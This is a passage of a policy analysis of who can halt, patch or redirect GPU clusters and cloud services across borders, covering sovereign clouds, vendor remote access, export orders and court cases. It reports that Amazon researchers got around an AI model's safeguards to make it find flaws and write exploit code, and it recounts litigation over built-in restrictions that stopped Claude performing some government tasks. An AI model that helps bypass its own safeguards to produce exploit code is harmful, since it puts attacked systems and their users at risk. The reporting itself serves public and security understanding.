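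Amazon could instead use its authority as owner. AWS chose to form a GmbH, and under German law the owner of a GmbH can normally give its managing directors binding instructions, although the articles of association can limit this power and directors need not obey an unlawful order. AWS says its articles give the directors and an advisory board additional rights. All five members of the advisory board are EU citizens living in the EU, and at least two have no affiliation with Amazon. But the board mainly gives advice, and one of the two managing directors also runs AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe.

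AWS promises customers 12 months' notice before it makes a material change to the articles or closes the region. Both promises have an exception for changes that the law requires, and AWS does not limit the exception to European law, so an American order might end the notice period, at least on AWS's reading of its contract. AWS also promises to challenge government requests for customers' content that conflict with EU law, but the addendum includes no similar promise about an order to stop the service.

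The third way is through a routine update, which could carry harmful code because American teams write the software that European staff install. Whether the code got through would depend on how closely those staff examined each release before installing it. None of the published commitments covers this, and InfoQ notes that users have asked whether anyone has audited the software for backdoors.

AWS has stronger evidence for the region's technical separation than for its independence from its owner. On 24 October 2026, AWS ran the region without its global network, which tested the equipment and staff but not how the directors would respond to an order from the owner in Seattle. AWS reports that it has not disclosed any business or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since July 2020. That record concerns requests for data. *Scientific simulation meets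 AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) describes a guide that graded seven of the largest cloud companies on control. The guide found that none had an answer to the CLOUD Act, the US law on access to data that providers store abroad.

AWS's staffing rules also fall short of the strictest German criteria. heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* describes one criterion that requires everyone with access to the provider's systems to be both an EU citizen and an EU resident. AWS's contract requires only one of the two. AWS says it is gradually moving to a workforce of EU citizens.

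### Foreign software run by a local company

In France, S3NS, which the defence and technology group Thales set up with Google, runs a cloud on Google's software. Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, has a similar role with Microsoft's software in German public administration. Bleu, which belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini, also uses Microsoft's software. The model predates Europe's interest in it. According to InfoQ, two independent Chinese companies, Sinnet and NWCD, operate AWS's regions in China.

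According to Rogers, the local company at S3NS employs the staff, runs daily operations and alone controls the encryption keys, while the foreign provider supplies the technology. If a company from H ran the example cluster this way, it could stop T's job, assign the servers to someone else and decide when to install updates. V's firm could do none of these things unless that company gave it an account.

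But the local company could not write its own fixes. If V's firm stopped sending new versions, the cluster would keep running. Each time someone found a new flaw, the local company could leave it open, block access to the affected part or switch that part off. It would have to give up services one by one or accept a growing risk of intrusion.

Slurm's users have a better option because its licence lets anyone repair the code. A commercial cloud platform is made up of many connected services, most of them closed-source, which the provider changes constantly. Even a local company with a copy of the source code would need engineers who understood it.

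S3NS's advantage over AWS's European cloud is that the company installing the updates and the company writing them have different owners. S3NS could refuse a suspicious update from Google without defying its own parent company, but it can only do this sparingly because each refusal leaves its software further behind Google's.

Google's main recent success in this field came in December 2025, when S3NS was certified under SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's scheme for trusted clouds. Rogers calls the result sovereignty "in a regulatory sense, even if it is not structurally sovereign". A French customer can show its regulator that it chose an approved service, which may protect it from blame if a foreign government obtains its data. Certification doesn't reduce the dependence on Google's engineers. Bleu was still waiting for its certificate in January 2026.

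Product names don't reliably show who runs a service. Rogers lists T-Systems Sovereign Cloud among domestic services with a domestic control plane, whereas heise online describes it as a cooperation with Google. The two sources also differ slightly on S3NS, which heise online says Thales operates "together with Google". A customer would need to know whether Google's staff have accounts on the running system or only send new versions of the software.

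A locally owned operator can also face foreign orders. In 2024 Canadian authorities tried to make the French company OVHcloud hand over data stored in Europe, on the grounds that it has a subsidiary and a data centre in Canada. According to Rogers, the case was still in progress in January 2026. A company from H with a branch in V could face similar pressure over the example cluster.

### The provider's equipment in the customer's building

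Some cloud companies will install and run their machines in a building the customer chooses. AWS offers two such services. Outposts extends AWS's services to a customer's site and connects the equipment to a regular AWS region. Dedicated Local Zones are larger installations for one customer. AWS describes them as "fully managed and operated" by AWS, whether they are in an AWS building or the customer's.

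The customer controls physical access to the machines, but has much the same control over their software as it would in an ordinary region. V's firm would write and install the updates, hold the passwords for the management controllers and decide which customer accounts could start work. The owner in H could cut the power or the network link. It could also bar V's technicians from the site, which would prevent repairs and eventually reduce the cluster's capacity. These powers would not let the owner run its own jobs.

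Physical possession still gives the hall's owner some advantage. If V's firm withdrew, the owner would have 16,000 GPUs on site, though probably not the legal right to use them, since the provider usually owns such equipment. In an ordinary cloud region, it would have no machines at all.

With Microsoft's Azure Local, the customer runs Microsoft's cloud software on its own hardware and can manage it through either Microsoft's public cloud or an on-site control plane. With the on-site control plane, the customer has roughly the powers that S3NS has over Google's software. The customer can halt and redirect the machines and choose when to install updates, but Microsoft still writes the updates.

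### What Microsoft added in October 2026

On 20 October 2026, Microsoft announced several additions to its Sovereign Cloud, a group of services it launched in June 2025. The main ones, described in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026), affect the three powers very differently.

Customers can now keep the master key for their data in hardware they own. A trusted third party can hold the hardware instead, according to *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026). As with any external key, T could halt its own job but would gain no power over the servers.

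Through a tool called Data Guardian, a European partner oversees remote logins by Microsoft's engineers to customers' running systems in the EU and four neighbouring countries. Production Touch Ledger records the engineers' access in a form that nobody can alter without detection. These tools make it harder for Microsoft's staff to interfere unnoticed, but they don't give the customer an administrator account or a way to run the service without Microsoft.

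Disconnected use shifts the most control away from the cloud provider, because it moves the control plane out of the public cloud. In November, Microsoft (2026) released a preview of a way to switch an Azure Local installation from the public cloud's control plane to a local one. Virtual machines keep running during the switch, and both they and the stored data stay where they are. Microsoft also made Foundry Local generally available. This software runs AI models on a customer's own machines, with or without a connection.

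This would not yet solve T's problem. Microsoft has announced support for NVIDIA's HGX B300 servers, but presents them as machines for running models and AI agents, not for training across thousands of servers. Dell, HPE and Lenovo are to supply tested systems, but Microsoft had not given full details of their availability. A government running an AI model for its own offices would benefit sooner than a company training one on 16,000 GPUs.

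PPC Land reports that Microsoft executives told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that they could not guarantee that French data in European data centres was safe from access by American agencies. In Microsoft's public cloud, Data Guardian and customer-held keys make such access harder to carry out or conceal, but the company is still subject to American law. Only disconnected use puts the machines beyond the reach of Microsoft's administrators, and the customer must then hire its own.

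### Rented bare-metal servers

A customer that rents bare-metal servers gets whole physical machines without the provider's virtualisation software. T's engineers would have root access to the operating system on all 2,000 servers. They could install their own copy of Slurm, create their own accounts and keep V's staff out of both. Nobody at V's firm could then quietly take capacity from T by changing a priority or quota.

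V's firm would normally still control the management controllers, and often the network processors, so it could switch off T's servers or wipe them and rent them to another customer. It has less precise power to redirect the cluster than a cloud operator has, because it can take back a server but can't choose which of T's jobs runs on the servers T keeps.

T would notice such a takeover immediately, unlike a lowered quota. A contract can protect T by limiting the reasons V's firm may restart or reclaim a server and by giving T a copy of the controllers' logs. It could also require notice before firmware updates.

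The arrangement also limits what V's firm knows. The firm can measure the servers' electricity use and network traffic, but it can't read T's job queue. If V's government asked which model T was training, the firm might know only that the GPUs were busy. An operator that ran Slurm for T would at least know the job names and the accounts that submitted them.

Previous customers can also create a risk through firmware. In 2019 Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM, made a harmless one-bit change to the management controller's firmware and gave the server back. When it rented the same machine again, the change was still there. A malicious customer could have left a harmful change for the next customer. IBM responded by reinstalling the controllers' firmware before passing servers to new customers. A tenant has to trust its provider to do this, because root access to the operating system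 doesn't let the tenant reliably inspect the controller.

### Colocation

In colocation, the site operator provides floor space, electricity, cooling and security, and the tenant brings its own machines. If T put the 2,000 servers in the owner's hall in H on these terms, T would be the cluster operator as well as the tenant. It would have the root passwords, the management controllers, the scheduler and the encryption keys. Its engineers could run the cluster from their own country and pay the owner's technicians to replace cables and broken parts on request.

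A foreign company can therefore have more control over a cluster in colocation than in any other arrangement, even though the building's owner is in H. The owner can cut the power, refuse entry and, if it supplies the network connection, disconnect it. But it has no account on any of the machines, so it cannot find out which jobs are running or choose them.

The owner can often cut power to individual racks without using the main breaker, because data centres commonly have separate circuits for each rack. With four servers to a rack, the cluster would fill 500 racks, and switching off one would leave 1,996 servers running. If T's job used all 2,000, this would stop the whole job until T's scheduler restarted it without the missing servers. If T held 40 spare servers inside its allocation, the owner could exhaust them by switching off ten racks, and switching off an eleventh would leave the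 job short. The owner can therefore stop a large training job by switching off about 2% of the racks, though this would also stop anything else running on them.

Given more time, the owner might also be able to redirect the machines. Colocation contracts typically let the landlord suspend service when a tenant stops paying, and some give it a claim on the equipment. If a court in H awarded the servers to the owner, the owner's technicians would have to reset every management controller and install new software. At 15 minutes a server, the resets alone would take ten people a little over six eight-hour days. The owner would then need a scheduler, storage and administrators, but nothing from T. T's encrypted data would be lost to both unless T had a copy elsewhere.

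Real clusters often combine these arrangements. If Microsoft resold its capacity at Sines in Portugal to another company, three firms could halt that company's work without its staff's agreement: Start Campus by cutting the power, Nscale through the management controllers, if it kept control of them, and Microsoft through its cloud accounts. Only Microsoft could normally reassign one customer's capacity to another without touching the hardware. To find out who can interrupt its work, a customer therefore has to ask for the contracts its supplier's service depends on, which the supplier may be unwilling to show.

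## Remote access that vendors and support staff keep

A cluster's contracts don't list everyone who can reach its machines. The owner in H could end its agreement with V's firm and hire its own engineers to take over the passwords, the certificate authority and the scheduler. H would then seem to have the powers to patch, halt and redirect. But a month later, a storage company in one country may still be receiving reports from the cluster, a network specialist in another may have a working login, and a former employee of V's firm may have a key that nobody removed.

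### Why access survives a handover

Owners keep some of these connections open because of warranties. Before replacing a faulty GPU under warranty, a server maker usually wants evidence of the fault. It may ask for logs, or for a login so that its staff can run tests. The owner can refuse, but may then have to pay for the repair. At Meta's failure rate, the example cluster would have some 1,300 hardware interruptions a year, so these requests would be frequent.

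Few people fully understand the network that joins 16,000 GPUs or the storage system that supplies them with data, and many of them work for the companies that make the equipment. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, told the news organisation ProPublica that only the people who work on Microsoft's underlying cloud services know enough to fix them. Even good engineers at H may have to call the vendor about the hardest faults, and the person who answers may be in a third country.

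Monitoring programs often keep running because nobody turns them off. Storage systems, network switches and cooling equipment can automatically report faults to their makers. V's firm may have turned on this reporting years earlier, under its own support contracts.

Old accounts are the hardest to find. When an engineer leaves V's firm, the firm disables her account at its identity provider. But engineers commonly log in to Linux servers with SSH, a program for secure remote access, and each server can keep its own list of the SSH keys it accepts. If she added her key to all 2,000 servers during an emergency, disabling her account leaves it on all of them. Backup and monitoring programs have accounts too, and administrators hesitate to change those passwords in case something breaks. H's engineers could remove the keys by reinstalling every server from a clean copy, but this would stop the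 cluster's work, and they would still have to check the network switches, the storage system and the management controllers separately.

### Reading, logging in and pushing changes

A support contract may use the phrase "remote access" for arrangements with very different risks.

Telemetry is data that machines send out automatically, such as temperatures, power use and error counts. A vendor that only receives telemetry can't patch, halt or redirect anything, but it can tell from power use when T's training run began, roughly how large it is and how often it fails. The vendor's home state might be able to order the vendor to hand over those records. Crash reports need more care than temperatures because they can include a copy of a server's memory, which could contain part of T's model or an encryption key.

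An interactive login lets a person abroad type commands, and the harm she could do depends on the account's rights. A storage specialist with root access to the storage servers but no account on the scheduler could delete T's checkpoints, but she couldn't give T's servers to anyone else. She works at human speed, and somebody in H can watch.

A vendor that can push changes can install software without logging in, so there is no session for anyone to monitor. The change can reach every machine at once, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage.

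The owner can classify a connection by what the vendor can send to the machine through it and what the machine does in response. A monitoring program that runs as root and downloads its own updates lets its maker change the machine, even if the contract lists it as telemetry.

### A support session from ticket to log

Say that the storage system starts dropping connections, T's job stalls and H's engineers can't find the cause. The vendor's specialist is in V. A carefully designed session would go like this:

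1. An engineer in H opens a ticket and attaches logs. She chooses what to include and can remove anything that identifies T.
2. The specialist asks for access to three storage servers for two hours and explains why. A manager in H can refuse, or allow one server instead of three.
3. A gateway in H, through which every outside login has to pass, issues a temporary credential that works only for this specialist, these servers and these two hours. H's staff can cancel it at any time.
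4. The specialist logs in and types commands. The engineer in H sees the same screen and can cut the connection.
5. The credential expires. The gateway keeps a recording and a list of commands where the specialist can't alter them, and H's staff check for anything she left behind.

H has the most control in the second step, before anyone has logged in. In the fourth step, the engineer can end the session but can't undo a command that has already run, and a command that deletes files may finish before she has read it.

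In a stricter design, the specialist would send each command as text for the engineer in H to run. The engineer could then refuse any single command, if she understood it. Microsoft used a version of this design on Pentagon systems for nearly a decade.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Pentagon requires anyone who handles its sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Engineers in many countries, including China, maintain Microsoft's cloud. To satisfy the rule, Microsoft had American "digital escorts" with security clearances enter the foreign engineers' commands for them. The arrangement, which ProPublica revealed in July 2025, covered data just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

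An engineer in China would file a ticket to take on a support job, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two met on a video call. The engineer briefly described the task, such as changing a firewall or installing a fix, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the Pentagon's system.

Most escorts could not judge what they were pasting. A contractor, Insight Global, advertised the job in January 2025 at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The ad required a security clearance but listed technical skills only as desirable. Erickson, who worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if an engineer sent a harmful program named "fix_servers.sh". Experience didn't help much, because the tasks varied widely. Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China. Even at 900 sessions a month, each escort would average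 only 18, spread over many products.

An escort could end a suspicious session and file a report. Microsoft also kept logs, scanned code automatically and had an employee in the United States review requests. One current escort thought these protections would eventually expose an engineer who installed a way in for outsiders, but added, "Will that get caught before damage is done? No idea." ProPublica wrote that it is difficult to know whether any escorted engineer ever attacked the government.

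The design also gave the customer little role in the session. According to ProPublica, a contractor hired for Microsoft typed the commands and a Microsoft employee reviewed the request. The Pentagon's IT agency at first had trouble finding anyone who had heard of escorts. Microsoft said it had disclosed the system, but a security plan that ProPublica later obtained did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. H's manager can refuse a session only if she knows that sessions take place.

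Microsoft announced within days of ProPublica's report that engineers in China would no longer work on the Pentagon's cloud. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain its systems, according to ProPublica. In August he ordered an investigation and an outside audit, partly to find out whether the engineers had left anything in the code.

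The rules that followed in September were less strict than his statement. According to ProPublica, they exclude staff from adversarial countries but let other foreigners work under escort. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system being serviced, and logs must record the identities of the escort and the engineer, their countries of origin, the commands and any changed settings. Federal guidelines already required qualified escorts for maintenance visits to government offices, so the Pentagon was largely applying an old rule to the cloud. The new logs should make an investigation like Hegseth's much easier, though they can't show what an engineer intended. ProPublica also found that Microsoft had used escorted foreign engineers in a separate cloud for civilian agencies, which the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers used.

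### A vendor with no login

Escorts guard against people who log in. In September 2026 an American appeals court accepted that a vendor could be a security risk without logging in, because its customer would need the next version of its product.

The vendor was Anthropic, an American company that makes the Claude AI models. Its contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth demanded terms that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March 2026 he designated the company a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. He relied on two laws, so two courts reviewed the decision.

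The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) examined what Anthropic could do to a model in use. After handing the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down, or see what users type. A monitoring program in the government version gives requests a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't intervene. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

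The government's argument changed as these facts came out. On 17 March Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk assessment, told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The court ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful. The law at issue covers sabotage by an "adversary", and the judge found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for public criticism. She also noted that many IT vendors could try to hide unwanted functions in an update.

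The other law, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. On 25 September 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under this law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. They also held that a supplier's good motives don't matter, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

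Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court's majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says its brief for the government made the same argument, that a vendor that can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

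Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Like Henderson, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, raises the concern that the majority treats ordinary licence terms as a threat.

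On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The September ruling stands in the meantime.

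The decision concerns American procurement and an American supplier, so it isn't binding in H. But its reasoning also fits NVIDIA's position in the example. NVIDIA can't log in to the cluster, yet H will eventually need firmware that only NVIDIA can sign. The majority's test is a poor guide for choosing a supplier, because almost every vendor of software that needs new versions would fail it. H would learn more by finding out how long it could safely stay on the current version and whether it could test the next one. Henderson's distinction is also useful, because H can negotiate over a restriction that a vendor states openly but has to search for a hidden one, and testing may miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions.

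### What the usual safeguards miss

The support session described earlier combines several common safeguards. Each of them leaves a gap:

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Time-limited credentials | A forgotten or stolen login stops working | Harm during the session, such as creating a second, permanent account |
| Local approval | Staff in H know about every session and can refuse it | A harmful command in a session that looked reasonable |
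| Session recording | Investigators can see who did what | The command itself, or a program whose contents never appear on screen |
| Limits on staff location | Fewer of the people who can log in are within a foreign state's reach | Harmful code from abroad, or a foreign order to the staff's employer |

After each session, H's staff can compare the list of accounts and keys with a copy from before it, which should reveal a second account. Harmful commands are harder to catch, because recognising one takes someone who knows the product about as well as the specialist does, and H might not have needed the session if it had such a person.

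People also approve requests less carefully when they get many of them. If one in ten of the cluster's hardware interruptions required a remote specialist, H's manager would receive about 130 requests a year, or one every three days. Nearly all would be genuine, and some would come at night, with 16,000 GPUs idle until she answered, so she would be tempted to approve routine requests in advance. She could reasonably do that for a login that can only read logs on one broken server, but a request for root access to the storage system justifies waking her.

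These safeguards do little about a vendor that can push changes. Limits on staff location may determine who sends a change, but sending it involves no remote session to approve, record or interrupt. To control these changes, the owner has to turn off automatic installation and test each new version on a few servers first.

### What ending remote access would cost

Vendors argue that customers who cut them off will wait longer and pay more for repairs. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who presented the escort system to officials, told ProPublica that the Pentagon had raised the idea of an all-American maintenance staff, but that the labour costs would have made the cloud too expensive for the government. Crowley had an interest in that conclusion, but the September rules give it some support, because the Pentagon kept escorted foreign engineers even after a scandal about them.

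Little public data shows how much slower repairs become. The best available figure is the American AWS engineer's remark that fixes for the separate European cloud can take a month instead of a day or two. The effect on the example cluster would depend on what had broken. If one in ten hardware interruptions put a server out of service until a remote specialist repaired it, thirty-day repairs would leave about 11 servers waiting on average, and T's 40 spares would cover them. A fault in the shared storage system could stop all 2,000 servers. Waiting 30 days instead of two would then waste

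28 × 24 × 16,000 ≈ 10.8 million GPU-hours.

Vendors therefore have a strong case for keeping remote access to storage and networks, which every job needs, but a weak one for individual servers. An owner that wanted to end most remote access could start by hiring its own storage and network specialists.

The case is weaker still for security fixes. A vendor can deliver a fix as a signed file, which H's engineers can install without giving anyone a login. Cutting off remote access delays a fix only if the vendor has to study the running cluster to write it, or if H's engineers are slow to install it. The Pentagon's use of Claude shows that a vendor can support at least some products this way, although a finished AI model changes much less in use than a storage system does.

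Microsoft's response in July 2025 also suggests that a vendor can sometimes change who provides support faster than its earlier arguments imply. Microsoft had relied on engineers in China for years, and it withdrew them from the Pentagon's cloud within days of the report. But it had qualified staff elsewhere who could take over. A small storage company whose six specialists are all in V could not do the same for H.

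## Government orders and export licences that reach a data centre abroad

A vendor that can log in to a cluster, or that writes its updates, is subject to orders from its own government. The law behind the order determines what the government can demand, and most of these laws cover much less than the vendor could technically do.

### Laws that demand data and laws that demand a stop

The US CLOUD Act of 2018, probably the law that cloud customers outside America worry about most, deals only with data. It requires American technology companies to hand over customer information for a criminal investigation, even if they store it abroad, but it doesn't let officials order them to stop a job. If V were the United States and served its firm with a warrant, the firm would copy T's files, possibly without T finding out, and the training run would continue.

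Governments use other laws to stop a service:

| Legal tool | What V's government tells V's firm | Likely effect on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Hand over data that the firm controls | T loses confidentiality, but its job continues |
| Sanctions | Stop dealing with a listed person, company or country | V's firm closes T's account if T is on the list |
| Export controls | Get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad | New GPUs and some software may not arrive; lawyers dispute whether the firm must also cut off remote users |
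| Licence conditions | Ship GPUs only if the recipient accepts certain rules | The owner in H has to screen, monitor or refuse tenants |

A country's sanctions apply to everyone under its jurisdiction at once. If it put an organisation on its sanctions list, the cluster operator, the storage vendor and the company that hosts the organisation's email might all cut it off in the same week. American sanctions mostly rest on an emergency powers law, under which the president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad.

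Export controls don't require an emergency and can begin with a private letter. The US Commerce Department can notify a company through an "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. According to a legal analysis on Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Sanctions and export controls can make V's firm halt T's work, but the firm still decides who gets the 2,000 servers next. The Defense Production Act is closer to a power to redirect a cluster, since it lets the US government make companies accept and prioritise defence-related orders. Using it on servers in another country would be new. The nearest example of a power to patch is Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018, which lets the authorities require a technology company to install software or build a new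 capability for an investigation, but not to introduce a systemic weakness.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both versions of one underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for a small group of organisations that use it to defend their systems. Customers use both models over the internet and never receive a copy.

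Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June to keep both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

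The order was an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence for any such access and, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

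AWS also sells access to Anthropic's models through a service called Bedrock. At 9:26 pm Washington time, AWS posted a notice, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". In about four hours, a letter to Anthropic had led AWS to withdraw a service from its data centres around the world. The notice mentions no separate government order to AWS.

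### Who kept access, and how service returned

Anthropic's other models stayed online, as did Mythos Preview, an older version that the order did not name. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had limited the preview to roughly 200 organisations. Two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed that they could still use it. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had also just gained full access.

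Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access after the order, while Outlook Business reports that ENISA had an invitation but Anthropic then refused it access. In both accounts, ENISA was shut out of a model that American companies kept using, and the wording of the order doesn't explain why.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

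In exchange, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Under the final letter, Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives customers no right to notice.

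### What the order stopped

The June case shows that a government can make a provider withdraw a hosted service worldwide within hours. It is much weaker evidence about control of clusters, because the order withdrew only two products. AWS told customers that they could keep using every other model, so its servers abroad kept running and were free to do other work. Nobody seized a machine, cut the power to a building or took an administrator account from its holder.

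A similar order about the example cluster would be easier to carry out. Anthropic had to cut off Americans because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners among its many users. V's firm has only a few tenants, knows where each is based and could stop T's jobs without disturbing anyone else. The disruption at home that made the June order costly for the United States would therefore do little to restrain V. If V lifted its order after 18 days, T would have lost

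18 × 24 × 16,000 ≈ 6.9 million GPU-hours,

or 30% of a 60-day training run, and V's firm could have rented the servers to somebody else in the meantime.

T's contract might not help either. Spencer Fane notes that many contracts have no remedy suited to an 18-day suspension, which is too long for the usual outage credits and may be too short to justify ending the agreement. It recommends specific terms for government-ordered shutdowns, such as a duty to notify the customer and help with moving to another service.

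### The dispute over the "kill switch"

Within hours of the June order, European politicians called it a kill switch. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who has challenged the EU's data agreement with the United States in court, said the order disproved the claim that Washington would never order a general disruption of digital services against Europe. Bruno Retailleau, a French conservative, warned that other countries could cut off a nation overnight if it depended on their technology. A European Commission spokesman concluded more mildly that Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

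The law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disagrees with the politicians that the order was an attack on Europe. He cites press reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. In his view, the order singled out foreigners because export law works that way. He found no other law that clearly applied and could quickly have stopped Americans from using an American model. American users then lost the models along with everyone else, which would be strange if the government had been targeting Europe.

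Christakis criticises the order's secrecy and the lack of notice to allies, and points out that it would have barred a French expert protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. He accepts that the dependence is real, since one government's decision made the models unavailable worldwide.

On the evidence so far, Christakis is probably right about the motive, but the owner in H has more reason to care about what V can do than about why it acted once. He and Latombe largely agree on what V can do, and part of his argument should worry H. If American law makes it easier to cut off foreigners than Americans, foreign customers are the easiest to disconnect. The letter of 26 June also weakens his point that Americans and foreigners lost access alike. For the next four days, the Commerce Department decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic described those it had reconnected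 as American. This shows that the government can restore a service selectively, though it doesn't reveal what the government wanted on 12 June.

### Microsoft's three cases in 2025

Three disputes in 2025 show that a shutdown can begin in different ways, although they involved Microsoft's email, office and storage services rather than GPU clusters.

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official. Both accounts agree that Khan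 was disconnected, but it is unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own staff did it, and how much choice the court had. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services because of the sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within days of the lawsuit and said it was discussing the matter with the EU. The restoration left open whether EU law obliged an American company to cut off an Indian customer. Like the Canadian demand on OVHcloud, the case suggests that an operator can face pressure from any state where it has staff, customers or money.

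Microsoft carried out the third shutdown without a government order. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft reviewed the claims and found evidence for some of them, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. *The Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere before the shutdown. How much data was stored, how the military used it and what Microsoft's managers had known remain in dispute.

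Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's content. V's firm could likewise decide from T's pattern of computer use that T had broken the firm's rules, however well T had encrypted its data.

Each of these customers lost a service but got a different remedy. Nayara could turn to a court in India, which Microsoft had reason to take seriously because it has a large business there. Microsoft restored the services without a final ruling, so the court's part in the outcome is uncertain. Unit 8200 apparently had time to move its data. A two-month training job on 16,000 GPUs is much harder to move, so T would depend more on quick access to a court.

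### Whether remote use counts as an export

The June order assumed that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is an export. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites Commerce Department advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export, as long as the customer received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the department's website in June 2026.

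Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that the order was lawful. Customers receive Fable 5's answers but never see its source code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Commerce could reply that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on many of those answers. The essay finds this unconvincing, because the same regulations let companies share finished programs with foreigners in the United States even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may not rule on the question.

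A Chinese company that rents GPUs in H over the internet receives the results of its computing but no chips. Under the older opinions, the rental isn't an export, so American rules that stop NVIDIA from shipping its best chips to China don't by themselves stop a Chinese company from using those chips in H.

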